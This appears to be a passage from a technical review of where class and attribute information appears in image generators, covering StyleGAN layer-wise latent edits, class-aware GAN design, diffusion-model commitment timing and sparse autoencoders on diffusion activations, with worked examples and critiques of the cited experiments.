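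One experiment tested whether later components act as a backup for neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict or constantly oppose them. It varied the strength of one or two of these neurons in each of four language models. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a constant opponent's response should change linearly with the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the verdict neurons. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between. The finding holds only within the neurons' normal range and may not apply to image generators.

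How much an ablation misses also depends on training. Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 neurons that contributed most in a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons. Accuracy fell to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not, because classification then depended on more neurons. Similarly, a generator that still produces trees after 20 channels are removed may use more channels for trees.

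Searching for whole sets of channels, as Bau and colleagues do, partly solves the problem of compensation, since a set can include the spare channels. Shapley values solve another part by giving spare channels credit, but they make the problem of abnormal inputs worse. On average, half of the other filters are off when a filter's contribution is measured, so much of its Shapley value comes from networks too damaged to produce a normal face.

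Instead of switching the brown-hair filters off completely, one could turn them down in steps of 10% and record the activations of the blond-hair filters in the later layers. If those activations stay flat and then jump, the blond-hair filters act as a backup. If the activations rise steadily from the first step, the brown-hair filters were already suppressing the blond-hair ones.

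## Changing the class or latent code at chosen layers

Switching channels off often gives the later layers values that don't occur in normal use. StyleGAN and BigGAN allow a less disruptive test, because each of their layers has its own input for the latent code. A researcher can run the network with a living-room code, switch to a bedroom code for only a few layers, and see which parts of the picture change.

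In style mixing, Karras and colleagues use different latent codes at different layers. In one example, they took the codes for the 16×16 and 32×32 layers from face B and the rest from face A. The resulting face matched B in hairstyle, smaller-scale facial features and whether the eyes were open, but kept A's pose, face shape and glasses.

During training, StyleGAN generated some of its images from two latent codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer, to encourage each code to affect only its own part of the picture. The layers' different roles are therefore partly a product of this training. But the training also makes mixed codes less abnormal for StyleGAN than a zeroed channel might be.

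### Measuring the effect of a layer's code

Yang and colleagues turned style mixing into a measurement. Their main StyleGAN, the mixed-room generator, has 14 layers and learned from 500,000 photographs of each type of room. For each concept, such as "bedroom" or "indoor lighting", they did the following:

1. Generate 500,000 pictures and score each one with an existing classifier. One classifier names the type of scene and another predicts 102 attributes. A third finds the line where two walls meet, and its distance from the centre of the picture stands for the layout. For colour they used a histogram of hues.
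2. Take the 2,000 pictures with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest, and fit a flat boundary between their latent codes.
3. Draw 1,000 new codes, push each one a fixed distance at right angles to the boundary, and score the pictures again.

The effect of the push is

Δs = (1/K) × Σ max(F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0),

where K is the number of codes, G the generator, F the classifier's score, n the direction of the push (with length 1) and λ its size, which they set to 2. To test a single layer, they replaced z with the scales and shifts that this layer receives.

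Suppose four rooms have "bedroom" scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before the push and 0.7, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 after it. The changes are 0.6, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5. The formula replaces −0.1 with zero, so Δs = 1.7/4 = 0.425.

Scoring again is necessary because a boundary can sort codes well even if crossing it does nothing useful. In a bedroom generator, even the least accurate boundary, the one for "railroad", sorted 72.3% of codes correctly. Nearly all the attributes looked equally important when ranked by boundary accuracy, but "wood" and "indoor lighting" stood out when ranked by Δs.

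But Δs ignores decreases, so it can be positive even when a push does not raise the average score. If a push raises the score by 0.1 in half the pictures and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest, the average change is zero but Δs is 0.05, the same as for a push that raises every score by 0.05. A fair baseline would be a push of the same size in a random direction.

### Layout, objects, attributes and colour

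The layers fell into four groups according to their effects. To check this grouping, Yang and colleagues edited 500 pictures at each group and asked 20 people which group worked best for each concept. Layers are numbered from 0, and StyleGAN has two at each grid size.

| Layers | Grid | What the code controls | People who chose this group for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4×4 | Layout | 95% |
| 2–5 | 8×8 and 16×16 | Objects and scene category | 90% |
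| 6–11 | 32×32 to 128×128 | Attributes, such as lighting and materials | 85% |
| 12–13 | 256×256 | Colour scheme | 75% |

The other 10% of choices for objects went to layers 0–1, and the other 25% for colour went to layers 6–11. People could choose only among the four groups, so the study supports the order of the groups but can't confirm the boundaries between them.

The choice of layer can matter more than the direction in which the latent code is moved. Yang and colleagues moved the code at layers 0–1 along the directions for layout, scene category, indoor lighting and colour, and only the layout changed each time. Moving it towards another scene category at these layers shifted the viewpoint at random. When they moved it towards indoor lighting at every layer, the furniture changed as well as the lighting, but when they did so only at layers 6–11, just the lighting changed.

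Part of this order follows from the architecture. After the code enters at layer 12, only one 3×3 convolution remains before the network computes pixel colours. Apart from the averages used in normalisation, each pixel then depends only on a 3×3 patch of cells, so a new code at layer 12 can't move a bed across the room.

Nothing similar stops the early layers from setting the colours. In the Progressive GAN they must help set them, because the whole latent code enters through the early layers. StyleGAN probably leaves colour to the late layers because the next normalisation would remove any tint that an early layer stored in the level of a channel. StyleGAN may therefore separate colour from layout in a way that a DCGAN does not.

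### Turning a living room into a bedroom

Yang and colleagues also used the mixed-room generator to find out what makes a scene a bedroom. They moved the latent codes of 500 living rooms across the boundary to bedrooms, and then on to dining rooms. Segmentation software labelled every pixel before and after.

Sofas turned into beds and pillows, and beds then turned into dining tables and chairs. Ceilings and floors mostly stayed the same. In one example, a lamp at the left edge of the living room remained in the bedroom. Yang and colleagues conclude that the generator shares some objects between scene types and replaces those that distinguish one type from another.

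Changing the code at layers 2–5 can turn one kind of room into another while keeping the layout from layers 0–1, which is direct evidence about an output class. The grids at layers 2–5 are also among those where single channels of the Progressive GAN match objects.

The pixel counts need a baseline, though. Sofas and beds are both large and stand on the floor, so many sofa pixels would fall on a bed even in an unrelated bedroom, and ceilings would match ceilings for the same reason. Comparing randomly paired rooms would show how much of the mapping comes from the push. The lamp is better evidence because it is small and could have been anywhere, but it is only one example.

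### BigGAN and the Progressive GAN

Yang and colleagues repeated part of the test on a 12-layer BigGAN trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The model's label already sets the scene category, so they tested only attributes. Pushing the code in the last six layers changed attributes more than pushing it in the first six or in all 12. In the Progressive GAN they could push only the whole code, which still changed some attributes of bedrooms.

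BigGAN is trained without style mixing, so it can help show whether the order from content to style depends on style mixing. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) kept the class label fixed and gave some layers the latent code of another picture. Changes nearer the output affected lower-level style, as in StyleGAN, but they found the effects "more entangled". A rough order can therefore arise without style mixing, though style mixing may make the separation cleaner.

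They also found that the same direction can have different meanings in different classes. One direction zoomed in or out in every class they tested, but another made pictures bluer, which could mean winter in one class and night in another. A direction found in bedrooms may therefore do something else in kitchens, even at the same layer.

### Letting a search decide where the label enters

Researchers can also ask where a generator benefits from knowing the class, instead of editing a finished network. *Searching Towards Class-Aware Generators for Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2020) used an automatic search to design a separate generator for each class. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

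Each generator has three blocks of three convolutions, and the search chooses between two types for each convolution. A regular convolution uses the same weights for every class. A class-modulated convolution multiplies the weights for each input channel by a factor that depends on the label, then rescales them much as StyleGAN2 does. Both types share the same underlying weights, so photographs from every class help train them. Nine choices give 2⁹ = 512 possible generators per class, or 2⁹⁰ combinations for ten classes.

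The search samples designs, generates pictures with them, and becomes more likely to sample designs that score well. The table gives the share of classes for which the search chose the class-modulated type, with the three convolutions of each block in the order Zhou and colleagues list them.

| Block | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| First, nearest the latent code | 100%, 50%, 90% | 85%, 56%, 71% |
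| Second | 30%, 60%, 40% | 37%, 54%, 43% |
| Third, nearest the image | 40%, 50%, 10% | 56%, 61%, 19% |

Class-specific convolutions are most common in the first block, but their share doesn't decline smoothly. On CIFAR-100, it averages 71% in the first block and 45% in each of the other two, while choosing at random would give 50% in every block. After the first block, only the last convolution stands out.

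The pattern also depends on whether the discriminator receives the label. When it didn't, the search rarely chose class-modulated convolutions, and the FID was 15.90 instead of 6.83 (lower is better). This makes sense, because nothing in training then checks whether the generator drew the right class.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the idea on a three-block BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10. They supplied the label to only some of the blocks, through either conditional normalisation, as in the original BigGAN, or class-modulated convolutions.

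| Blocks that receive the label | FID, conditional normalisation | FID, class-modulated convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.11 | 6.91 |
| First and second | 7.39 | 7.00 |
| First and third | 7.28 | 7.29 |
| All three | 7.55 | 7.15 |
| Second | 7.97 | 8.15 |
| Second and third | 8.02 | 8.06 |
| Third | 10.60 | 9.96 |

The four versions with the label in the first block all perform better than every version without it there. These four differ so little that another training run might reorder them, but the poor result for the version with the label only in the third block is hard to attribute to chance.

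Zhou and colleagues explain the result by the order that Yang and colleagues found. If early and middle layers settle the layout and the objects, the label is most useful there, while different classes can share the late layers that handle light and colour. A simpler explanation is that a label supplied in the first block can affect every block, whereas one supplied in the third can only reweight features that the network computed without it. So the best place to supply the label needn't be where the class becomes visible in the maps.

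### Mixing classes at different depths

With conditional normalisation, a generator can take its scales and shifts from different classes at different depths. Shahbazi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Conditional GAN Transfer with Knowledge Propagation across Classes*, used this to teach a BigGAN new classes from few photographs. At layer l, the scale for a new class is a weighted sum of the scales for the old ones,

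γ(l, new) = s(l, 1) × γ(l, 1) + … + s(l, N) × γ(l, N),

and the shifts follow the same rule with their own weights. The convolutions stay fixed. A new animal could thus take its shape from one old class and its colour from another.

Shahbazi and colleagues trained the method on 20 kinds of animal faces. To see what each layer contributed, they started with the first layer's weights s at every layer, then switched to each layer's own weights one layer at a time. The early layers mostly changed the shape, and the later ones added colour and finer detail.

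They also say that an ablation study supports using separate weights for each layer, but in its closest comparison, separate weights did worse. When they transferred a BigGAN from ImageNet to five scene classes, a simplified version of the method reached an FID of 81.2 with separate weights and a better 79.8 with the same weights at every layer. The pictures of animal faces are therefore better evidence that the layers play different roles, although they are only examples.

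Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, blend two classes to find pictures that an image classifier cannot clearly assign to either. They start with the code for a picture of one class, such as a car, and take a second code from the class that the classifier ranks second. They mix the two codes in a different proportion at each layer of a class-conditional StyleGAN, and an optimiser searches for the proportions that produce such ambiguous pictures. In their account, the first three layers of StyleGAN2 tend to set shape and perspective, the next four texture and finer structure, and the rest colour. Using a truck's code in only the last layers would therefore give a car in the truck's colours.

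### Controls made of a single channel

A layer's code changes hundreds of channels at once. In StyleGAN2 each channel has one scale of its own, and Wu and colleagues looked for attributes that a single scale controls. They collected pictures with an attribute, such as grey hair, and measured how many standard deviations each channel's scale lay from its average over all generated faces. They ranked the channels by

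θ = |mean of these differences| / (standard deviation of these differences).

If a channel's scale averages 2 standard deviations above normal in grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5, its θ is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The researchers then changed the 30 highest-ranked channels one at a time and checked the pictures by eye.

For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute without obvious side effects. The table places each attribute at the layer of its highest-ranked channel.

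| Grid | Attributes |
|---|---|
| 8×8 | Glasses, fringe |
| 16×16 | Smile, wavy hair, receding hairline, hat |
| 32×32 | Gender, earrings, goatee, double chin, suit |
| 64×64 | Black, blond and grey hair, sideburns |
| 128×128 | Lipstick |

Shapes mostly come before colours here too, but the order is not strict. The fringe has eight channels, spread over three grid sizes, and each produces a different hairstyle. Black and blond hair share their top channel, so one channel can control two categories.

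The other ten attributes include "young" and "chubby". Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, all associated with age, but none for youth. A scene category may work the same way, with separate controls for the bed, the pillows and the lamp but none for "bedroom". More than a quarter of the local channels in their bedroom generator act mainly on the bed, but the generator can't be used to settle this question because it has only one output class.

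### Recent uses of layer-wise codes

Most of these studies rely on classifiers to identify what changed. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* avoids this by training a StyleGAN2 on 10,080 artificial pictures of objects whose properties are all known. The pictures combine 20 shapes, four kinds of illumination, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three artistic styles. A separately trained encoder converts each picture into 16 codes, one per layer.

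To measure how much a layer's code X reveals about one factor Y, such as gloss, the study computes

I(X; Y | Z) − average of I(X; Y shuffled | Z),

where Z stands for all the other factors. The first term is the information that X adds once Z is known. The second is the amount that appears by chance when the labels are in random order. Shape and illumination were in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. A weighted sum of the numbers in layer 6's code put the pictures in almost the right order of gloss, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

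These values describe where the encoder puts the information. If layers 6 and 7 could both control gloss, the encoder might use only one of them, and the other would seem unrelated to gloss. But in the study, directly changing the codes at the middle layers did change gloss and style.

The paper then uses the middle codes to steer Stable Diffusion XL, a much larger image generator. In a test, 21 people each arranged five pictures from matte to glossy. They put 79% of this method's pictures in exactly the right place, compared with 66% for GPT Image 1.5, a general-purpose image generator controlled by text.

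*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which predicts human-readable concepts from StyleGAN codes, assumes this coarse-to-fine order. It extracts features from each layer's code separately before combining them, to keep coarse and fine properties distinct.

### Codes, maps and classifiers

These experiments all change a layer's input, but few examine its activation maps. Replacing a living-room code with a bedroom code at layers 2–5 can change the maps at every layer from layer 2 onward, including layers whose own codes stayed the same. The maps at layers 0 and 1 can also differ between bedrooms and living rooms, even though pushing the codes there changes only the viewpoint. Comparing every layer's maps before and after changing the codes at layers 2–5 could connect the two kinds of evidence by showing at which depth the difference begins to look like a bed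 replacing a sofa.

The classifiers can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier recognised lipstick on women but could miss it on men, and that their grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on women. An edit that makes a face more feminine could therefore raise the lipstick score without adding lipstick. They measured the change in the score instead of its sign, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues could not study the layout of churches because their layout classifier works only on indoor scenes.

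Correlations in the training photographs cause similar problems. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) describes an editing method that was meant to give a man a fringe. The method also changed the codes of the layers for gender and face shape, and of those for make-up, because most of the training faces with a fringe were women's.

### How the order varies between networks

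Even among StyleGANs, the layers that control the same property can be at different depths. In the room generator of Yang and colleagues, the 256×256 layers control colour, but colour control starts at 64×64 in both the generator of painted objects and the 18-layer face generator of *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*. Layer numbers and grid sizes from one of these networks are therefore poor guides to another.

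Some of the disagreement arises because similar names refer to different concepts. Illumination appears in layers 0 to 5 for the painted objects, together with shape, while indoor lighting appears in layers 6 to 11 for rooms. Illumination here means the direction of the light, which determines where large shadows fall. Indoor lighting is closer to whether the lamps are on, which a generator can show by brightening parts of a room it has already formed.

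The order in which layers control colour and shape can differ outside GANs. *CoFi-UCGen* (2026) generates flowers by feeding codes into a diffusion model at different depths. Codes at the early layers changed the number and arrangement of the petals, as one would expect from StyleGAN. But codes at the middle layers changed the colour, and those at the deepest layers changed how far the flower had opened, so colour came before fine shape.

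## Diffusion models: class structure across layers and denoising steps

A GAN makes an image in one pass, so the layer is enough to locate where a class appears. A diffusion model runs the same network many times, so locating a class requires both the layer and the denoising step.

### Depth and denoising step

To make training examples, researchers mix images with random noise. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, write the noisy image at step t as

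xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε,

where x₀ is the original image, ε is noise with a variance of one, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict ε. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often over 50 steps. "Early" steps below are therefore the noisiest ones.

Diffusion models commonly use one of two types of network. A U-Net shrinks the grid of activations, often to 8×8, then enlarges it again, with skip connections between layers whose grids are the same size. A diffusion transformer keeps the same grid size throughout. Both usually feed the prompt or class label into many layers at every denoising step.

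A layer computes each channel with the same weights at every denoising step, so a channel's activation maps can be compared across steps but not across layers. However, the network also receives the step number, which can rescale channels, so the same channel may still function differently at early and late steps.

When a sampler adds no noise after the start, the initial noise and the prompt determine the finished image, so the noisy image at every step contains all the information about the class, as every layer of a DCGAN does. Other samplers add fresh noise at each step, which can still change the class, so information about the class increases over the sequence. In both cases, a single layer can contain less of this information than the noisy image, because skip connections carry some of it around the layer.

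### The step at which a sample commits to a class

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, worked out when this happens in a model that has no label input and chooses between two classes itself. Their test interrupts generation at time t and makes two copies of the half-denoised sample. Each copy continues with its own fresh noise, and a classifier checks whether both end in the same class. If a sample has probability p of ending in class A, both copies do so with probability p², and both end in class B with probability (1 − p)². The expected share of matching pairs is

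φ(t) = average of p² + (1 − p)² over samples.

This is 50% if every sample could still go either way and 100% if all of them have committed.

One can also start from a finished image, add noise up to time t, denoise it again with fresh noise and count how often the class stays the same. If denoising exactly reverses the noising process, the old and new images are related in the same way as the two copies, so this fraction is also φ(t). Copying a half-denoised sample is uninformative if the sampler adds no fresh noise, because the two copies are then always identical.

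Biroli and colleagues measure time so that the original image is multiplied by e⁻ᵗ. They predict that commitment happens around

Λ × e⁻²ᵗ = 1, or t = ½ ln Λ,

where Λ is the variance of the training images along the direction in which they vary most. The formula assumes that this direction separates the classes.

Suppose an image has 1,024 pixel values, which average +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Λ is then about 1,024, so t is 3.47 and the image keeps 1/32 of its contrast. The class means of a single pixel are only 0.06 standard deviations apart, far too little to see. But adding up all 1,024 pixels separates the classes by 2 standard deviations, enough to sort 84% of samples correctly. The formula for φ then gives these values:

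| Contrast that remains | t | Separation of the classes, in standard deviations | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 4.85 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 1/64 | 4.16 | 1 | 60% |
| 1/32 | 3.47 | 2 | 78% |
| 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 | 97% |
| 1/8 | 2.08 | 8 | Over 99.9% |

In this example, the class is almost settled while the image still looks like pure noise, and a simple sum can decode it well before it becomes visible.

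Biroli and colleagues trained U-Nets on five sets of real photographs, each with two classes, such as pandas and seashores. The predicted time ranged from 0.56, when 57% of the contrast remains, to 2.05, when 13% remains. In each set, the measured share of matching pairs rose from 50% to 100% around the predicted time. The five curves looked much alike once time was divided by the predicted time.

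For pandas and seashores, increasing the image size from 16×16 to 32×32 pixels raised Λ from 3.05 to 12.11 and the predicted time from 0.56 to 1.25. The two classes therefore separate earlier in generation when the images are larger. Since Λ depends only on the training images, a difference in commitment time between two models does not necessarily reflect a difference in their layers.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, had described the same kind of transition in a model with just two data points, −1 and 1. At first the denoising process pulls every sample towards zero. Once the data points are multiplied by more than

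√(√2 − 1) = 0.64,

zero becomes unstable, and each sample moves towards one of the two points. Random fluctuations long before this moment fade away, and those long after it are too weak to reverse the choice, so the outcome depends mostly on the noise around the transition. The same stability condition for two images of 1,024 pixels, one with every pixel at 1 and the other with every pixel at −1, gives a critical value of about 0.02, close to the 1/32 (0.03) above.

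To test the idea on real images, Raya and Ambrogioni skipped the earliest steps and started from pure noise at a later one. As they started later, image quality stayed roughly constant up to a point and then fell sharply. This suggests that the first steps contribute little. But the quality score doesn't measure which class an image belongs to, so the copying test is more direct evidence about commitment.

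Later work extends the theory to other kinds of diffusion. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that models of discrete data commit under the same criterion. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates that, when a model generates two kinds of data together, the commitment time depends on how strongly the two are coupled.

In text-to-image models, a prompt such as "a dog" sets the class before the first denoising step, so the theory applies to what the prompt leaves open, such as the breed or whether the dog is indoors.

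### Sparse autoencoders on image models

The commitment tests use only the network's inputs and outputs. Most of the recent work on the network's internal activations uses sparse autoencoders, although researchers disagree about whether the features these autoencoders find are better units of analysis than single channels.

On an image model, the autoencoder's input is the list of channel values at one position of the grid, so an 8×8 layer supplies 64 lists per image and denoising step. Many versions keep only the k largest features for each list and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing the sum of the features. Plotting one feature's value at every position gives a map that can be read like an activation map.

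Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained autoencoders on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image U-Net. They generated images from 200,000 prompts and recorded what each of three attention blocks added to its input at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. Each block and step had its own autoencoder, which turned 1,280 channels into 5,120 features. With 20 features active at each position, the autoencoders for the prompted runs explained 45% to 65% of the variance, so the feature maps leave out a large part of what the blocks do.

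To name the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from another 40,000 prompts and used software to outline the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if the IoU between their areas was above 0.5, ten times the cut-off in *GAN Dissection*. One feature could receive several names.

### Predicting and changing the layout

They then used the named features to predict where objects would appear in 5,000 new images. For each grid position, they averaged the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) for the names of the most active features. The predicted region for a noun in the prompt, such as "church", consisted of the positions where this average was close enough to the noun's vector.

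In the middle block of the U-Net, the predicted regions had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the finished objects at the first denoising step, when the network's own estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable. The score levelled off by the middle of the denoising sequence. Blocks with a 16×16 grid gave more accurate regions than the middle block, whose grid is 8×8.

Part of the 0.26 may be chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 30% of the image would score about 0.18, and the main object of a photograph is often near the centre. The DDIM sampler in its usual form adds no fresh noise, so the initial noise and the prompt had already fixed the layout. The result is about how early in denoising simple features reveal part of that layout.

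Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features during generation. To move an object, they added its feature directions in one quarter of the grid and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and all four quarters. To change the style, they added the direction for "cartoon", "painting" or "sea and sand" at every position. They counted a style edit as successful if the image became more similar to that concept according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

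| Steps changed | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average rise in style similarity | Visible change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Chance would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time, so only the early edits moved objects reliably. Early style edits changed the image most but mainly rearranged it. Any rise in similarity counted as a success, so even edits with random effects would succeed about half the time. The average rise is more informative, and it was three times as large for middle edits as for early or late ones. This order, with layout first and style later, resembles the order across StyleGAN's layers.

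The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Tinaz and colleagues set the strength of the layout edits to 4,000 for the early steps, 400 for the middle steps and 1,000 for the late steps. Stronger edits in the middle steps might have moved more objects, but the edits there already distorted the images, so stronger ones might only have distorted them more.

One edit at the middle stage was meant to move a large book into another quarter of the image. The book stayed where it was, and a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a second book. So a region's object class can still change at a stage when objects are hard to move.

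### Following features across steps and blocks

Tinaz and colleagues trained each autoencoder separately and matched features across steps afterwards. For example, they matched the "cartoon" feature from the middle step to the feature at each other step whose names had the most similar word vectors. This method compares only names, so it doesn't show that the matched features respond to the same thing. They also found that the average similarity between the names of different features fell from 0.43 at the first step to 0.34 at the last, so the features became more distinct.

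Huang and colleagues instead trained one autoencoder for all steps of a layer in PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. It first adjusts each channel value x to

x × (1 + scale) + shift,

where the scale and shift depend on the step. Averaged over 28 layers, this lowered the reconstruction error on new images from 0.0123 to 0.0102, or by 17%. A feature can now be followed throughout generation without any matching, and Huang and colleagues report features for object classes, for parts of a scene and for three-dimensional shape.

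A shared feature may be active at every step simply because the network carries the same content forward. To remove this repetition, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded activations at six steps in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used a linear formula to predict each step's activations from the previous recorded step. The prediction accounted for 67% of the variance, and they kept only the remainder. For example, if a signal has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the prediction is "no change", the remainder is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which marks the step where the signal first appeared.

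A single autoencoder was trained on the first activation and the five remainders together, so that each feature describes how activations change over time. Of its 3,840 features, 64% had at least 60% of their weight on a single transition between recorded steps, compared with 4% of features in an autoencoder trained on the unprocessed activations.

To test whether these features can show when a change occurred, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, using 290 pairs of prompts and four possible switching times. The time courses of the five features that changed most identified the right time in 60% of cases. The autoencoder trained on the unprocessed activations did so in 25%, the same as chance.

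They also switched the class label in DiT, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, at one of three times. A classifier using the five most informative features identified the correct time in 62% of cases, compared with 54% when the features came from an autoencoder like that of Huang and colleagues. With all features, the figures were 80% and 51%. Earlier switches cause larger changes, which helps the classifier identify the time. When the researchers removed these differences in size, the two methods were equally accurate with five features.

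These tests show the timing of a class change that the researchers made. In an ordinary run, the label is present from the first step, and the tests don't show when the network starts using it to form the shape of a particular animal.

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) also covers depth, using one set of 10,240 features for four attention blocks and all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion XL. A small adapter for each block first converts its activations to a common form. The shared autoencoder left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with an average of 49.2% for four separate ones. However, Lei and Yao ran the separate autoencoders in the one-step setting they were trained for, so the improvement doesn't show that sharing features is better in itself.

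Within each of the four blocks, the features that best represented a concept changed during generation. Their overlap with the top five features at the start fell from 0.75 to 0.49 in the earliest block and also fell in the other three. Some of this change may be due to chance, since repeating the selection with different random seeds changed about three of the ten features chosen for each concept.

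For most concepts, the share of activity also shifted from the earliest block to later ones as denoising went on. A later block's share can rise even if its own activity doesn't. If the earliest block's activity falls from 80 to 40 while a later block's stays at 20, the later block's share rises from 20% to 33%. Lei and Yao report that activity in the earliest block did decay. But for trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, they also show individual features in a late block that become more active over time, so at least some of the shift comes from increased late-block activity.

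The features also don't match classes one to one. Feature 6,223 was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses and followed the animal's body in each, so "horse" would have to be a combination of this feature and others. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse, a person sometimes appeared with the horse's outline or in its place. This fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that the layout settles first.

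### Class embeddings that look almost identical

Diffusion transformers such as DiT turn a class label into a list of numbers, the class embedding. They add it to a similar list for the step number, and the sum sets the scales and shifts in every block. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these sums for the 1,000 ImageNet classes in six models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. The average similarity between classes was 0.90 in DiT and between 0.98 and 0.995 in the other five models, although all six generate recognisably different classes.

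Much of the similarity comes from the step number, which is the same for every class at a given step. Without it, the average similarity was between 0.52 and 0.85. Suppose two class embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Adding the same step embedding of length 10, at right angles to both, raises the similarity to

(10² + 0) / (10² + 1²) = 100/101 = 0.99.

The difference between the two lists hasn't changed. If the network computes its scales and shifts as weighted sums of these numbers, as Pham and colleagues describe, the difference between two classes' scales hasn't changed either. A similarity of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean the network treats the classes almost alike.

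Drawn as strips of colour, the lists for a goldfish and a church would probably look the same, because the large shared values would dominate the colour scale. Activation maps can have the same problem if they share a large component. Subtracting the average over all classes at the same step removes that component. Maps from different steps shouldn't be mixed, since they can differ more between steps than between classes.

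Pham and colleagues also set some of the 1,152 numbers to zero at every step to see which matter. The table gives their results for REPA, one of the six models. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises the images clearly and finds many different classes among them.

| Numbers set to zero | How many | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.17 | 176 |
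| Those below 0.01 in size | 448 | 7.21 | 172 |
| Those below 0.02 | 762 | 9.22 | 125 |
| Those below 0.05 | 1,110 | 56.23 | 20 |
| Those above 5 | 2 | 7.85 | 164 |
| Those above 1 | 8 | 523.76 | 2 |

They conclude that about two-thirds of the numbers are largely redundant. That seems fair for the smallest 448, but removing 762 lowered the Inception Score by 29%, which suggests that the small numbers help produce clear classes.

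The collapse after removing the eight largest numbers doesn't show that they encode the class, because they are part of a sum that also carries the step number, and a network without that information may fail at denoising altogether. The variation between classes is better evidence because the step is held constant. Pham and colleagues found most of this variation in 15 to 20 of the 1,152 numbers, so researchers who want to see class differences could start by plotting those.

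### Generating class features first

In most diffusion models, researchers have to search for where class information is readable. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RevFlow, a generator designed to start by producing class information in a readable form.

They began with DINOv3-L, an existing network that analyses images and whose weights they kept fixed. Its deep layers separate classes well, while its shallow layers retain colour and detail. With each channel averaged over the image, a linear probe identified the right one of 1,000 classes 77.7% of the time at layer 23, but only 23.2% of the time at layer 7. RevFlow goes through these layers in reverse:

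1. From the class label and noise, it generates the values that layer 23 would have for an image of that class.
2. From these values and new noise, it generates the values for layer 7.
3. A decoder turns the layer 7 values into pixels.

Both generation stages are diffusion-like processes with 25 steps each, and they share most of their weights.

The label enters only in the first stage and can influence the image only through the generated layer 23 values, so the class can be decoded from these values and has its causal effect through them. In a DiT, by contrast, the label enters every block at every step, so no single layer has to encode it.

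Shi and colleagues also tested whether the order helps. All versions in the table used the same number of sampling steps and trained for only five passes through ImageNet. The last column shows how closely the decoder can reproduce a real image from its layer values.

| What the model generates before the pixels | FID | Reconstruction (decibels, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, then layer 7 | 1.96 | 30.25 |
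| Layer 23 only | 2.65 | 19.87 |
| Layer 7 only | 15.94 | 30.25 |
| Layers 23, 16 and 7 | 2.51 | 30.25 |

Leaving out the deep layer made the images far worse, even with the same decoder. Shi and colleagues explain this with a measurement on real images, in which the class label accounts for only 4.2% of the variation in the layer 7 values, while a linear prediction from layer 23 accounts for 57.4%. Generating layer 23 first therefore leaves much less variation for the second stage to model. Because training was so short, the gap is mainly evidence that this order speeds up learning, and a model that generates only layer 7 might catch up with more training. Adding a stage at layer 16 also made the results worse, so more levels between class and detail don't automatically help.
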